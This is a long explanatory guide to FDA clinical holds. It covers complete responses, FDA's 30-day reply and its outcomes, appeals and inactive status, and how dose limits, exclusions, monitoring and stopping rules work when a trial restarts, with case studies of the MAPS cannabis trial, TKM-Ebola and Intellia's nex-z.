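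The sponsor must also decide whether to file early or wait for more data. If FDA has asked for a six-month animal study and the sponsor files an interim report after two months, FDA will probably find the response incomplete or continue the hold. But while the sponsor waits, patients lose access to the drug, staff may leave, and a long hold can leave the IND inactive.

A partial response lets reviewers see the finished work earlier, but they have no deadline to answer it. It is most useful if the sponsor wants to find a problem with its approach before spending more money. A better option may be to propose a smaller trial that the existing evidence already supports and continue the long study in parallel. The sponsor would then file a complete response for the smaller trial, explaining why that trial does not need the long study's results.

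### Assembling the filing and avoiding common failures

The cover letter should have "CLINICAL HOLD COMPLETE RESPONSE" in large, bold capitals at the top and state that the sponsor believes it has answered every hold issue. The filing also needs a signed Form 1571, the standard cover form for submissions to an IND. FDA staff recommend restating each deficiency in the body of the response and putting the answer directly below it. This makes an unanswered item easy to spot, ideally before submission.

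A sponsor should submit answers to FDA's non-hold comments, and any new trial, separately from the complete response. CBER does not have to review answers to non-hold issues within 30 days, even if they arrive with the complete response. Extra material can also distract reviewers and raise new questions. FDA can continue a hold over a deficiency it first discovers in the response, even if the sponsor has resolved all the original ones.

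Another common weakness is promising evidence that FDA needs before it can decide. If FDA says it cannot judge the heart risk without an animal study, a promise to run the study gives it no new evidence about that risk. A commitment to future tests is the right remedy when FDA objects that a protocol has no heart monitoring, provided the sponsor writes the tests into the protocol with a schedule and a rule for stopping treatment. Before submitting the response, the sponsor can check whether a reviewer could make the safety decision using only what is in the filing.

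The response should also include unfavorable results that bear on the risk. FDA can inspect the sponsor's records, and it can propose to terminate an IND that contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits required material information. A sponsor that hides a bad result therefore risks losing the IND as well as a round of review.

### MAPS and the trial of inhaled cannabis

Companies rarely publish their hold responses, but the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), a US research organization, has released a redacted one. It concerned MJP2, a Phase 2 trial that would compare inhaled cannabis with a placebo in veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). MAPS submitted the protocol in March 2021, and FDA put the study on hold that May.

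According to MAPS's *Phase 2 Study of Cannabis for Veterans with PTSD (MJP2) Regulatory Correspondences* (2022), MAPS responded to only some of FDA's comments in November 2021, because FDA had asked it to. On December 27, FDA continued the partial hold. In a progress report to the state of Michigan, which funded the study, MAPS estimated that timelines had slipped by five months and described work to address FDA's concerns about the placebo cannabis. If FDA asks a sponsor to answer only part of a hold letter, the sponsor should get written confirmation of whether the remaining items could still keep the trial on hold.

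MAPS met FDA in June 2023 to discuss the hold. In November, MAPS (2023) filed another complete response that reflected the meeting and addressed FDA's latest comments. FDA continued the hold four weeks later. In its later decision on MAPS's appeal, FDA (2024) listed the four remaining issues as the proposed dose, smoking, vaping, and the enrollment of people who had never inhaled cannabis.

MAPS had reason to resist some of these restrictions. It wanted to study cannabis as people use it, so it had chosen the dose and methods of inhalation to match. A trial of a low dose in another form might have been safer, but researchers would have learned less about the cannabis that veterans were already smoking. MAPS had a weaker case for enrolling people who had never inhaled cannabis, since it could have studied the drug's effects in experienced users first.

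In August 2024, MAPS appealed the hold through FDA's formal dispute process. The Office of Neuroscience denied the appeal on September 19, leaving the hold in place, but MAPS (2024) reported that the two sides had agreed on three key issues, so the appeal had narrowed the disagreement.

The resulting filing, MAPS's *Continued Clinical Hold Complete Response* (2024), is dated October 8. It follows FDA's advice closely, giving the required heading, the IND number, the study's full title and the date of the hold letter so that staff can match it to the right file. MAPS (2024) said the response addressed all four issues and incorporated the guidance and updated conclusions in the appeal decision. MAPS could now rely on the views of an office above the division that had imposed the hold, an advantage it had lacked in earlier rounds.

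Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears Phase 2 Study of Cannabis for PTSD Treatment in Veterans* reported that FDA then cleared the trial, after five partial hold letters in about three years. The sequence suggests that the appeal helped, but MAPS also had several earlier rounds of comments to work from. Other sponsors could try to get clearance sooner by asking for a meeting as soon as a continued hold shows that they and the reviewers disagree about the trial's purpose, not just the quality of the evidence.

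## FDA's 30-day reply and its possible outcomes

Once FDA has the sponsor's complete response, it must reply in writing within 30 calendar days. The reply must remove the hold or keep it in place, and give the reasons. The hold regulation doesn't set a deadline for the sponsor, which can take weeks or years to prepare its response.

### How the 30 days run

The 30-day period starts when FDA receives the response, not when the sponsor sends it. In its 2000 guidance, FDA therefore advises sponsors to make sure the response reaches the correct document room and to send a copy of the cover letter to the staff contact named in the hold letter.

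An incomplete response doesn't start the 30-day period. CDER reviewers have 14 days to identify one, and those days count toward the 30. If they take all 14 to confirm that a response is complete, they have 16 days left to finish assessing it.

CBER can use the full 30 days, so a sponsor that has heard nothing by day 29 can't tell whether CBER is about to decide on the hold or to say that the response was incomplete and the 30 days never started. The sponsor may want to ask the project manager after two weeks whether the team has accepted the response as complete.

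Sponsors sometimes send more information after the 30-day period has started. Under the 2000 guidance, such an amendment does not by itself extend the deadline. The division can review the new material in the time remaining or start a new 30-day period from the date it received the amendment. If FDA receives an extra laboratory report on day 25, it might still decide by day 30, or it might take until day 55.

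This matters most when reviewers ask for something during the 30 days. For an IND already in effect, FDA's manual for CBER calls for staff to try to settle any remaining hold issues with the sponsor before the deadline, which could help the sponsor avoid another round of review. But the guidance's rule on amendments has no exception for answers that FDA requested, so a sponsor should ask whether its answer will restart the clock. A restart is still usually better than a refusal, because a refused sponsor has to prepare a new complete response before it gets another 30 days.

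### The three decisions FDA can make

**FDA lifts the hold.** The trials may proceed as the sponsor proposed. FDA can tell the sponsor by telephone or email, and the sponsor doesn't have to wait for the letter that follows. The rules FDA proposed before 1987 would have let only the division director cancel a hold. At a commenter's request, FDA agreed to let someone else do it on the director's behalf and to let permission to restart be given by telephone. At CDER the director still makes the decision, but a project manager can pass it on.

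**FDA replaces a full hold with a partial one.** Some work may proceed, under restrictions that the sponsor did not propose. The regulation mentions only removing or maintaining a hold, and the 2000 guidance counts a partial hold as maintaining it. FDA must therefore explain why it is keeping the remaining restrictions. To remove them, the sponsor must file another complete response, which gives FDA another 30 days to reply.

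**FDA continues the hold.** This happens when the response does not resolve every deficiency, or when reviewers find new ones. If a sponsor resolves four of five deficiencies, the hold may stay in place, although FDA could let part of the work go ahead if the fifth affects only one trial.

CBER can also combine these decisions in one letter. Suppose FDA has stopped two trials under the same IND, one in adults and one in children, over a manufacturing problem. If the sponsor fixes the problem but its response includes a new study showing harm in young animals, CBER could let the adult trial restart and keep the trial in children on hold.

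FDA can't reasonably ignore a danger just because it learned of it late, particularly when the evidence comes from the sponsor's own response. Even so, the rule on new deficiencies can seem unfair to a sponsor that has done everything in the hold letter. A new objection to material that FDA had from the start is harder to excuse, since the sponsor could have dealt with it in the first round. Neither center's manual distinguishes between objections based on new evidence and objections to material FDA already had.

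### Why silence does not restart a trial

If FDA does not reply by day 30, the trial stays on hold. The eCFR states that a sponsor may not proceed until FDA has notified it that the hold has been lifted. By contrast, a trial under a new IND may begin if FDA has not objected within 30 days.

The difference exists mainly because a division director has already found grounds to stop the trial by the time a complete response arrives, whereas nobody at FDA has yet done so when a new IND arrives. Often patients have been harmed, or animal results suggest they could be. If silence allowed a restart, a trial that FDA had judged unsafe or inadequate would resume after a missed deadline without anyone having checked the sponsor's fixes.

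FDA's definition of a hold also includes the need for permission. Under the 2000 guidance, a sponsor on hold must submit information and wait for FDA to review it and say that the work can proceed. If FDA asks for information but the sponsor can begin a new protocol without waiting for the review, FDA has not imposed a hold.

Sponsors and patients bear the burden of FDA's delays, because a late reply leaves a trial idle even if the sponsor has fixed everything. When reviewers know they will miss the deadline, they must call the sponsor to discuss the review's progress and what they are doing to finish it. FDA's manual for CDER also requires staff to record why they were late, but neither step allows the trial to restart.

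A rule that let trials resume on day 31 would put more pressure on reviewers, but it might not get many more trials restarted. A reviewer who ran out of time could recommend a short letter continuing the hold, and the sponsor would then have to start another round. Under the present rule, a late reviewer can finish the assessment and reach a favorable decision on day 35.

### The clause FDA deleted in 1998

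Until the late 1990s, the regulation made an exception for holds whose terms let the sponsor resume the trial without further notice from FDA after making a stated correction. For example, if FDA had stopped a trial until the sponsor added a weekly blood test to the protocol, the hold order could have let the sponsor add the test and restart on its own.

FDA deleted this clause in its December 1998 rule, saying it did not reflect how the agency used holds. The agency argued that if a sponsor could fix a problem without FDA checking the result, the problem did not need a hold, and the two sides could generally settle it by discussion. FDA also wanted to end confusion about whether a sponsor was on hold and how it could get the hold lifted, and to stop different parts of the agency from treating INDs inconsistently.

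The argument is persuasive for simple corrections made before a trial has stopped. It is weaker when FDA has to stop a trial immediately and the repair turns out to be easy, because the sponsor must then wait for permission even if nobody doubts that the repair works. But FDA can give permission by telephone on the day it receives the response, so the delay can be short. The wait also lets FDA confirm that the sponsor has made the right correction. Otherwise, a sponsor might add the blood test but set the threshold for stopping treatment too high to protect participants.

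### "Any written request" and the complete response

The same 1998 rule introduced the 30-day deadline. Before that, the regulation set no time limit for FDA to answer a sponsor that had submitted its corrections and asked to restart. Congress had ordered the change in the 1997 Modernization Act, but the act and the regulation are worded differently.

The act requires that a sponsor receive a written decision, with reasons, within 30 days after FDA receives "any written request" to remove a hold. The sentence of the act that FDA quotes in its 2000 guidance does not mention a complete response, but the regulation requires FDA to reply within 30 days only if the sponsor both requests removal of the hold and submits a complete response to the issues in the hold order.

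When it issued the rule, FDA described the statute as if it already contained the second condition. It expected no significant objections, so it used a fast procedure for uncontroversial changes. In a letter to Congress about renewing the fees that drug companies pay toward FDA's reviews, the Secretary of Health and Human Services had endorsed a commitment to answer complete responses within 30 days. The letter gave FDA's reading some support, but it couldn't change the statute.

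FDA's version has a practical advantage over a literal reading of the quoted sentence, which would let a sponsor send a one-line request every month and receive a reasoned decision each time, even if it had done nothing about the deficiencies. FDA would be free to refuse every such request, and presumably would, but answering them would leave its reviewers less time for sponsors that had addressed their deficiencies.

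The disadvantage is that FDA decides whether its own deadline applies, because the 30 days begin only if reviewers judge the response complete. Reviewers who are short of time therefore have an incentive to find something missing. This is a bigger concern at CBER, because its test for completeness is harder for sponsors to check themselves than CDER's.

FDA's discretion is limited because it must tell the sponsor within 30 days what a complete response would need. CBER sends this notice by letter, so in practice the sponsor gets a written refusal with reasons in about the time the act allows. However, the 2000 guidance lets staff give the notice by telephone. A sponsor that gets a call should ask for the list of missing items in writing, to avoid another incomplete response and to have a record if it later disputes the finding.

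### How often FDA replies on time

FDA also made the 30-day reply a performance goal under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which lets it collect fees from drug companies. For fiscal year 1998, it committed to answering at least 75% of complete responses on time. The goal rose to 90% for fiscal years 1999 to 2002 and is also 90% for 2023 to 2027. FDA is still legally required to answer every complete response within 30 days, even though the goal is only 90%.

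FDA's latest *Performance Report to Congress*, for fiscal year 2025, shows that the agency answered on time 263 of the 288 responses it received in fiscal year 2024, or 91%. The other 25, nearly 9% of responses across the agency, were answered late, although CDER's manual calls a missed deadline a "rare event".

The preliminary figures for fiscal year 2025 are slightly worse. FDA received 239 responses. By September 30, 2025, it had answered 197 on time and missed the deadline for 25, while 17 were still within their 30 days. Excluding those 17, the on-time rate was 89%. FDA said it might still meet the goal, but it could do so only by rounding. Answering all 17 on time would bring the final rate to 89.5% (214 of 239), which FDA reports as 90%.

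FDA attributed the result to the loss of review staff. A heavier workload can't explain it, since the number of responses was 18% below the average of the previous five years. FDA had also filled only 17 of the 44 positions it had promised that year under the fee program, and blamed the shortfall on a government hiring pause. The final figures will appear in the report for fiscal year 2026, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Dashboards*.

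These percentages measure only whether FDA replied within 30 days. An on-time letter counts the same whether it continues the hold or lifts it, and a reply one day late counts the same as one three months late. The goal also covers only complete responses, so a filing that FDA sent back as incomplete does not count as a delay. The 2000 guidance bases the measurement on commercial INDs, which usually belong to companies, so the results may not reflect how long a university researcher would wait.

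### A worked calendar

This invented example shows how much time a sponsor can lose by filing an incomplete first response. FDA stops a trial by telephone on March 1, 2027, and sends the hold letter on the last permitted day. The sponsor files its response on May 10 but leaves out the report of an animal study. After FDA points out the omission, the sponsor needs 14 days to add the report and file again. FDA takes the full time allowed at each step and then lifts the hold.

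| Event | Date at CDER | Date at CBER |
|---|---|---|
| FDA imposes the hold | March 1 | March 1 |
| FDA sends the hold letter (30 days) | March 31 | March 31 |
| FDA receives the first response | May 10 | May 10 |
| FDA says the response is incomplete (14 or 30 days) | May 24 | June 9 |
| FDA receives the complete response | June 7 | June 23 |
| FDA lifts the hold (30 days) | July 7 | July 23 |

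If the first response had been complete, both centers would have had to decide by June 9. The missing report delayed that deadline by 28 days at CDER and 44 days at CBER, although the sponsor needed only 14 days to supply it. The delays differ only because the centers have different amounts of time to tell a sponsor that its response is incomplete.

Suppose the sponsor in the CDER example sends an extra analysis on June 28, three weeks after its complete response. The division still has to decide by July 7 if it can review the analysis in the nine days left, but if it restarts the clock, the new deadline is July 28. A sponsor might do better to hold back useful but inessential data until FDA has decided, as long as the data do not bear on participants' safety.

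If CDER has not replied by July 7, the trial remains on hold. The sponsor can press for an answer, but the missed deadline does not allow its investigators to give anyone the drug.

### Trying again or disputing the decision

A sponsor whose hold continues can file another complete response. The regulation doesn't limit the number of attempts, and FDA has 30 days to reply to each one. Filing again is usually sensible when FDA has asked for evidence that the sponsor can produce. FDA's letter must state why the hold remains, so the sponsor can use it as a checklist for the next response.

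If the sponsor wants FDA to reconsider instead, the procedure depends on the kind of disagreement. For an administrative problem, such as a late reply or a meeting FDA has failed to schedule, the sponsor first approaches the project manager and can then go to FDA's ombudsman, who investigates such complaints and tries to settle them. A complaint that FDA has overlooked a report in the filing also looks administrative. A scientific dispute, such as whether that report contains enough data, goes first to the reviewers.

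FDA chose this mostly informal system in 1987. It had originally proposed a single formal appeals process, which had already been available for more than a year. Critics found that process too complicated for minor disputes and too rigid for major scientific ones. FDA largely agreed, and noted that sponsors had rarely used it successfully.

Some commenters also wanted the right to take major scientific disputes to one of FDA's standing committees of outside experts. FDA refused because there could be many disputes and the committees met fairly infrequently, though it kept the power to refer major policy questions to a committee. Sponsors therefore have no guarantee that anyone outside FDA will review a disputed hold.

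A sponsor can appeal formally to officials above the division, as MAPS did for its cannabis trial. FDA aims to answer at least 90% of these appeals within 30 days. It answered 15 of 16 on time in fiscal year 2024. For fiscal year 2025, it had answered all six completed cases on time, and one was still pending. The annual number has fallen from 35 in fiscal year 2020. These figures count FDA's responses, and one appeal can produce several. They also include disputes that aren't about holds, so they can't show how often sponsors overturn a hold.

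An appeal does not suspend the hold. A sponsor that expects a long argument could keep working on the studies FDA asked for, in case it loses. It could also ask FDA to let an undisputed part of the trial resume in the meantime.

### Inactive status and termination

FDA may make an IND inactive once every trial under it has been on hold for a year, so a sponsor can't leave an IND on hold indefinitely. In the calendar above, FDA could have done this from March 1, 2028, if the hold had covered the whole IND and never been lifted. A partial hold that lets one trial continue doesn't count toward the year, but FDA can also make an IND inactive if no one has enrolled in its trials for two years.

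Commenters in 1987 asked FDA to make a held IND inactive only when the sponsor had stopped contesting the hold. FDA refused because it wanted to be able to "clear the books" and thought a year was generally more than enough time to resolve the deficiencies. Before making an IND inactive, FDA must notify the sponsor and give it 30 days to argue for keeping the IND active. FDA accepted that an unfinished dispute over the hold could be a good reason to do so, so a sponsor in the middle of an appeal has reason to answer the notice.

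Once an IND is inactive, the sponsor must tell its investigators and return or dispose of all remaining stocks of the drug. It no longer has to file annual reports, which some sponsors may welcome, and sponsors can request inactive status themselves. Losing the drug supply could delay a later restart by much longer than FDA's review would, particularly if the product takes months to make.

Work under an inactive IND may restart 30 days after FDA receives the sponsor's new plans unless FDA imposes a hold, so the sponsor can proceed without a reply, as with a new IND. Under the hold regulation, however, a trial on hold can resume only after FDA has notified the sponsor. These two provisions conflict when an IND became inactive because of a hold. The safer reading is that the old hold still applies, since otherwise a sponsor could escape an unresolved safety problem by waiting for its IND to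 lapse. The sponsor should get written confirmation that the hold is no longer in effect before treating anyone.

If FDA terminates an IND after five years of inactivity, the sponsor can still propose new trials under another IND. FDA also said in 1987 that trade secrets in the old file would stay confidential.

FDA doesn't have to wait that long if it has stronger grounds. Under eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*, it can propose termination if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, which is also a ground for a hold. In Phase 2 or 3, it can also do so on convincing evidence that the drug does not work for the purpose under study. A sponsor that keeps failing to resolve a hold might therefore face termination, although a failed response is not a ground in itself.

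When FDA proposes to terminate an IND, the 30-day deadline falls on the sponsor instead of FDA. A sponsor can take as long as it likes to answer a hold letter, at the risk of inactive status, but it loses the IND if it doesn't answer a termination proposal in time. If it answers in time but fails to persuade FDA, it can request a formal hearing. The hold regulation doesn't offer a hearing, so FDA can repeatedly refuse to lift a hold and keep a trial stopped for years without having to defend its reasons at one.

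## Setting the conditions for restart: dose, enrollment, eligibility and monitoring

The hold regulation does not prescribe conditions for a restart. FDA and the sponsor have to match them to the hazard, because whether a condition works depends on how the drug causes harm.

### Lower doses and staggered dosing

A lower or capped dose reduces risk if the harm increases with the dose. It is most useful against side effects that are common above a certain dose and rare below it. Some severe reactions depend mainly on a patient's immune system or genes, and a lower dose might not prevent them. A cap can also fail if the drug accumulates in the body, because exposure then rises even at a constant daily dose. A lower dose may also work less well, so participants could face much of the original risk for less benefit.

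With staggered dosing, investigators treat one participant or a small group and wait before treating the next. This limits how many people receive the drug before a problem appears, though it does not protect the first participant. Suppose a trial treats 10 new patients a week and a liver injury takes three weeks to show up. By the time doctors detect the first case, about 30 patients may have had the drug. If investigators had waited four weeks after treating the first patient, only that patient would have received it.

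The wait between patients has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. A three-day gap could reveal a reaction that begins within hours of an infusion, but it would miss the liver injury. But treating 20 patients one at a time, four weeks apart, would take 76 weeks from first to last, so it usually makes sense to stagger only the first few.

### Enrollment limits and exclusions

An enrollment limit reduces the number of people who could be harmed, but not each participant's risk. If a drug seriously injures 1 patient in 100, the expected number of injuries is 0.2 among 20 patients and 3 among 300. The limit is most useful if someone reviews the results before the sponsor enrolls more people, because if enrollment continues regardless of the results, the limit only slows the trial.

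Excluding high-risk patients lowers the average risk if investigators can identify those patients in advance. Suppose a trial of 1,000 people would produce 10 injuries, five of them among the 200 participants with liver disease. Excluding those 200 prevents five injuries. But if the sponsor replaces them with 200 other people, about 1.25 injuries should be expected among the replacements, so the total falls from 10 to 6.25 instead of to 5.

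After only one or two injuries, the sponsor may not know which patients are at high risk. An injured patient might have been old, had heart disease and taken several other medicines, and any of these could be unrelated to the injury. Excluding a group of patients also leaves little evidence about the drug's safety for them if doctors later prescribe it to that group.

### Added tests, preventive treatment and stopping rules

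An added test reduces harm only if doctors can act on the result. If a test shows that a daily pill is harming a patient, the patient can stop taking it. After a one-time gene therapy, there is no next dose to withhold, so early detection helps only if doctors can treat the damage.

Tests also produce false alarms. If 1 patient in 300 develops a real injury and 5% of the others have a misleading result, doctors will see about 15 false alarms for every real case. They might then react too slowly to the real one, or give many patients a treatment they don't need.

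Preventive treatment means giving another medicine to make the reaction less likely. Steroids given before an infusion, for example, can suppress an immune reaction. This assumes that the immune system causes the harm. Steroids also raise the risk of infection, among other side effects, and could hide early symptoms.

A sponsor may use preventive treatment to raise the dose, and the higher dose can cancel some of the gain in safety. Arbutus Biopharma's *Form 10-Q* (2015), a quarterly financial report, describes a Phase 1 trial of a hepatitis B drug in which the company added steroids so that it could test higher doses. The investigators reached 0.4 mg per kilogram of body weight, the highest dose they tried, without a dose-limiting side effect. That result alone can't show that the steroids were the reason.

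A stopping rule states in advance which results will halt the trial again. Without one, the people deciding whether to continue may be tempted to explain away each new injury. Suppose the rule is to stop if two of the first 20 patients have a serious liver injury. The rule will stop the trial about 93% of the time if the true risk is 20%, about 26% of the time if it is 5%, and only about 0.2% of the time if it is 1 in 300. Stopping after a single injury would raise the 26% figure to about 64%, but it would also halt more trials because of bad luck.

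The rule also has to define which injuries count. If it counts only those caused by the drug, an investigator can keep the trial going by blaming another illness. Counting every serious injury prevents this but causes more unnecessary stops, especially in trials of very sick patients.

### What a small restart can reveal

Sponsors often restart with a small group, and seeing no harm in that group can look more reassuring than it is. If each patient has the same probability *p* of being harmed, the chance that none of *n* patients is harmed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

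With no events in 20 patients, the formula gives an upper limit of 3/20, or 15%, and the exact figure is 14%. This result therefore does not rule out a harm that strikes about one patient in seven. The chance that a harm striking 1 patient in 300 would not appear in the first 20 patients is (299/300)^20, or about 94%. The table gives exact figures for several group sizes.

| Patients treated without an event | 95% upper bound on the risk | Chance of missing a 1-in-10 harm | Chance of missing a 1-in-300 harm |
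|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 66% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% | 94% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Below 0.1% | 37% |
| 900 | 0.3% | Below 0.1% | 5% |

A small restart is therefore good at detecting common harms but very poor at detecting rare ones. If FDA stopped the trial because of a rare injury, the first 20 patients would probably avoid it even if the new conditions did nothing to prevent it.

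*n* should include only patients who took the drug and have been followed long enough for the harm to appear. If half of the 20 received a placebo, *n* is 10. If the harm takes six months to appear and only five treated patients have reached six months, *n* is 5.

The sponsor also has to decide what to do with the results from before the hold. Suppose one of the first 100 patients was injured, and the next 20, treated under new conditions, were not. If the new conditions made no difference, all 120 patients should be counted together, giving an estimated risk of 1 in 120 and an upper bound of about 4%. If they did change the risk, only the latest 20 patients can be used to estimate it, and the upper bound is 14%. A sponsor can't count the earlier patients as evidence of safety while leaving out the injury among them.

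### How a protocol amendment makes a condition binding

Doctors in a trial follow the protocol, so the sponsor has to write each restart condition into it, not just promise it in a cover letter. Under section 312.30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a sponsor must submit an amendment for any protocol change that significantly affects participants' safety or, in Phases 2 and 3, the study's scope or scientific quality. The section's examples include dropping a safety test as well as adding one, so a sponsor that promised extra liver tests can't drop them without submitting an amendment.

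The amendment must describe the change, identify the submission containing the earlier protocol, and cite any technical information in the IND that supports a clinically significant change. The sponsor can submit the amendment to FDA before or after the ethics board approves the change, and FDA does not normally have to reply. A sponsor on hold would instead include the revised protocol in its complete response, so that FDA can judge the conditions before the trial resumes.

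After the restart, investigators must follow the revised protocol. The ethics board and the sponsor must approve an investigator's planned departure in advance, unless it removes an immediate hazard, according to a 2008 FDA inspection manual quoted by HHS, the US health department. FDA can also propose to terminate an IND if investigators depart substantially from a trial's protocol. But the manual recognizes limited exceptions, such as enrolling one patient who does not meet the entry criteria. A sponsor that has just excluded high-risk patients should be reluctant to agree to such exceptions, because a few could bring back the danger.

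A sponsor can later relax a condition through another amendment, unless FDA imposed it through a partial hold. The amendment can include specific questions for FDA, but section 312.30 sets no deadline for FDA to answer, so a cautious sponsor may have to choose between waiting and going ahead without an answer.

It may be better to write into the protocol, at the time of the restart, how the limits will be relaxed. For example, the protocol could cap the dose at 100 mg until 20 patients have completed 12 weeks and a monitoring committee has reviewed their results, then allow 200 mg. FDA could assess the whole sequence before agreeing to the restart. It should check that the first stage is large enough to reveal the harm that caused the hold, since the committee could learn very little about a rare injury from 20 patients.

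### TKM-Ebola: different limits for patients and healthy volunteers

TKM-Ebola was an experimental drug from Tekmira Pharmaceuticals that used short strands of RNA, packed in tiny fat particles, to stop the Ebola virus from making proteins it needs. BioCentury's *TKM-Ebola* reported that Tekmira had tested single doses of 0.075 to 0.3 mg/kg in 19 healthy volunteers. At the higher doses, one volunteer had cytokine release, a surge of immune signals that can be life-threatening. Tekmira next planned to give 12 volunteers repeated doses of 0.06, 0.12 or 0.24 mg/kg.

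On July 3, 2014, Tekmira (2014) announced that FDA had put the trial on hold. In its hold letter, FDA asked for data on how the drug might cause cytokine release and for changes to the repeat-dose plan to protect the volunteers. Tekmira (2014) responded on July 21 that it understood the mechanism and expected to resolve the hold by the end of the year. It also said the repeat-dose plan reflected the intense treatment a patient dying of Ebola would need, which helps explain why the plan was hard to justify in healthy people.

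Meanwhile, an Ebola epidemic was spreading in West Africa. On August 7, Tekmira (2014) announced that FDA had changed the full hold to a partial one, so that people infected with Ebola could potentially receive the drug. Repeat dosing of healthy volunteers remained on hold. Tekmira had not yet completed its response to the hold letter, so FDA did not wait for an explanation of the cytokine release.

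FDA said that using the experimental Ebola treatment in a different population, such as patients with the disease, "might have an acceptable risk-benefit balance" (quoted in Gaffney, 2014, *FDA Partially Lifts Clinical Hold on Experimental Ebola Treatment*). An Ebola drug might save a patient's life, but it gives a healthy volunteer no medical benefit. *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* (Singh, 2015) used the case to argue that partly lifting a hold is a valuable alternative to an all-or-nothing decision in an emergency.

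FDA changed the hold again in April 2015. The agency let healthy volunteers receive repeated doses of 0.24 mg/kg a day but kept higher doses on hold, according to CenterWatch's *FDA modifies partial clinical hold on Tekmira's TKM-Ebola IND*. The table below shows how the limits changed.

| Date | Healthy volunteers | People infected with Ebola |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Trial on hold | Not permitted under the IND |
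| August 2014 | Repeat dosing still on hold | Permitted; Tekmira announced no dose limit |
| April 2015 | Repeat dosing permitted at 0.24 mg/kg a day | Still permitted |

The new limit of 0.24 mg/kg was 20% below the highest single dose that volunteers had tolerated without steroids (0.3 mg/kg), but equal to the highest repeated dose in Tekmira's original plan. The revised trial replaced the three planned dose levels with a single group, who would receive the drug or a placebo for up to seven days. A volunteer who took all seven doses of the drug would receive 1.68 mg/kg in total, more than five times the highest single dose tolerated without steroids. The limit would therefore protect volunteers better from a reaction to one large infusion than from harm that built up over the week.

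Patients in Sierra Leone received a higher dose. *Experimental Treatment of Ebola Virus Disease with TKM-130803* (Dunning, Sahr and colleagues, 2016) reports on a trial of a version of the drug adapted to the West African strain. The trial ran from March to June 2015 with approval from Sierra Leone's ethics committee and drug regulator. Adults with Ebola received 0.3 mg/kg a day for up to seven days, and doctors could reduce this to no less than 0.24 mg/kg if they suspected a toxic reaction. That minimum was the highest dose FDA allowed for healthy volunteers. The researchers had reason not to go lower, since all the monkeys given the earlier version at 0.5 mg/kg a day had survived, but only two-thirds of those given 0.2 mg/kg.

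The trial combined several of the conditions described above. The first four patients started treatment one at a time, each only after the previous patient had received at least three doses or died. An independent committee reviewed their results before the trial opened to others. Staff watched for a reaction during each infusion, which took at least two hours, and checked the patient's vital signs for about eight hours afterwards. The lead doctor limited how many patients could receive the drug each day so that staff could watch all of them. This arrangement suited a reaction that starts within hours of an infusion.

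The trial at first excluded children and pregnant or breastfeeding women. The committee was to consider admitting them after 15 patients had been treated, but the trial stopped after 14. The stopping rule was based on a target survival rate of 55%, which the researchers had chosen after studying the records of 1,820 adults with Ebola. Of the 12 treated patients who lived at least 48 hours after admission, three survived to day 14. The researchers estimated the survival rate at 27% (95% confidence interval, 6% to 58%) and stopped enrollment because the trial could no longer show that the drug met the target.

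Staff gave 56 doses to 14 patients and saw one possible infusion reaction. Dunning and colleagues concluded from this that patients tolerated the infusions well, but with so few patients, the proportion who react could be as high as about 30%. Limiting the dose by body weight also did not reliably limit exposure. *Pharmacokinetics of TKM-130803 in Sierra Leonean patients with Ebola virus disease* reported that drug levels in the blood exceeded their targets and that the drug accumulated in the sickest patients.

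Tekmira suspended development in July 2015, as CIDRAP's *Experimental Ebola drug shelved; study explores virus clearance* reported. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry for the healthy-volunteer trial, *Safety, Tolerability and Pharmacokinetic First in Human (FIH) Study*, lists it as terminated. FDA therefore probably never had to decide whether to raise the 0.24 mg/kg limit.

### Nex-z: two trials released five weeks apart

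Nexiguran ziclumeran, or nex-z, is a one-time gene-editing treatment from the US company Intellia Therapeutics. It disables the gene for transthyretin, a protein that can form harmful clumps in the heart and nerves. Intellia was testing it in two Phase 3 trials. MAGNITUDE enrolled patients whose main problem was heart disease, and MAGNITUDE-2 enrolled patients with an inherited form of transthyretin disease that damages the nerves.

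In October 2025, a MAGNITUDE patient developed a life-threatening rise in liver enzymes. The case met Hy's Law, the criteria doctors use to recognize drug injuries that could lead to fatal liver failure. Intellia paused dosing in both trials, and FDA then put both on hold. The patient died a few days later. Fierce Biotech's *After patient death, FDA lifts hold on 1 of 2 late-stage trials* gave the reported cause of death as septic shock and noted that the patient had several other illnesses. Intellia thought nex-z had probably caused the liver injury but did not know how, or why this patient was affected.

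BioSpace's *Intellia’s CRISPR Gene Therapy Free To Move Forward* (2026) describes two earlier warnings: a large rise in one patient's liver enzymes in 2022, which resolved without treatment, and a case of life-threatening liver toxicity that Intellia reported in May 2025. Investment analysts had dismissed the 2025 case as a "non-concern."

The FDA lifted its hold on MAGNITUDE-2 in January 2026. Intellia agreed to monitor patients' liver tests more closely and raised the trial's enrollment target from 50 to 60. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair listed the higher target among the changes for the restart, but enrolling more patients doesn't make treatment safer for anyone. It might improve the trial's data, though it also exposes more people to the risk.

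MAGNITUDE followed on March 2, with stricter conditions. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA fully releases clinical hold on Intellia CRISPR gene therapy trials*, Intellia would exclude patients with certain liver problems, recently unstable heart disease, or an ejection fraction below 25%. Ejection fraction is the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. A value below 25% means severe heart failure. In both trials, Intellia would monitor liver enzymes more closely and advise doctors on short courses of steroids for patients whose enzymes rose.

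The exclusions may do more to prevent deaths than to prevent liver injuries. A patient with a very weak heart is less likely to survive a serious liver injury, but nobody has shown that a weak heart makes the injury more likely. Doctors give the steroids only to patients whose enzymes are already raised, and the drugs will help only if inflammation or an immune reaction contributes to the damage and treatment begins in time. Early detection is especially important because doctors can't reverse the gene edit, and there is no later dose to withhold.

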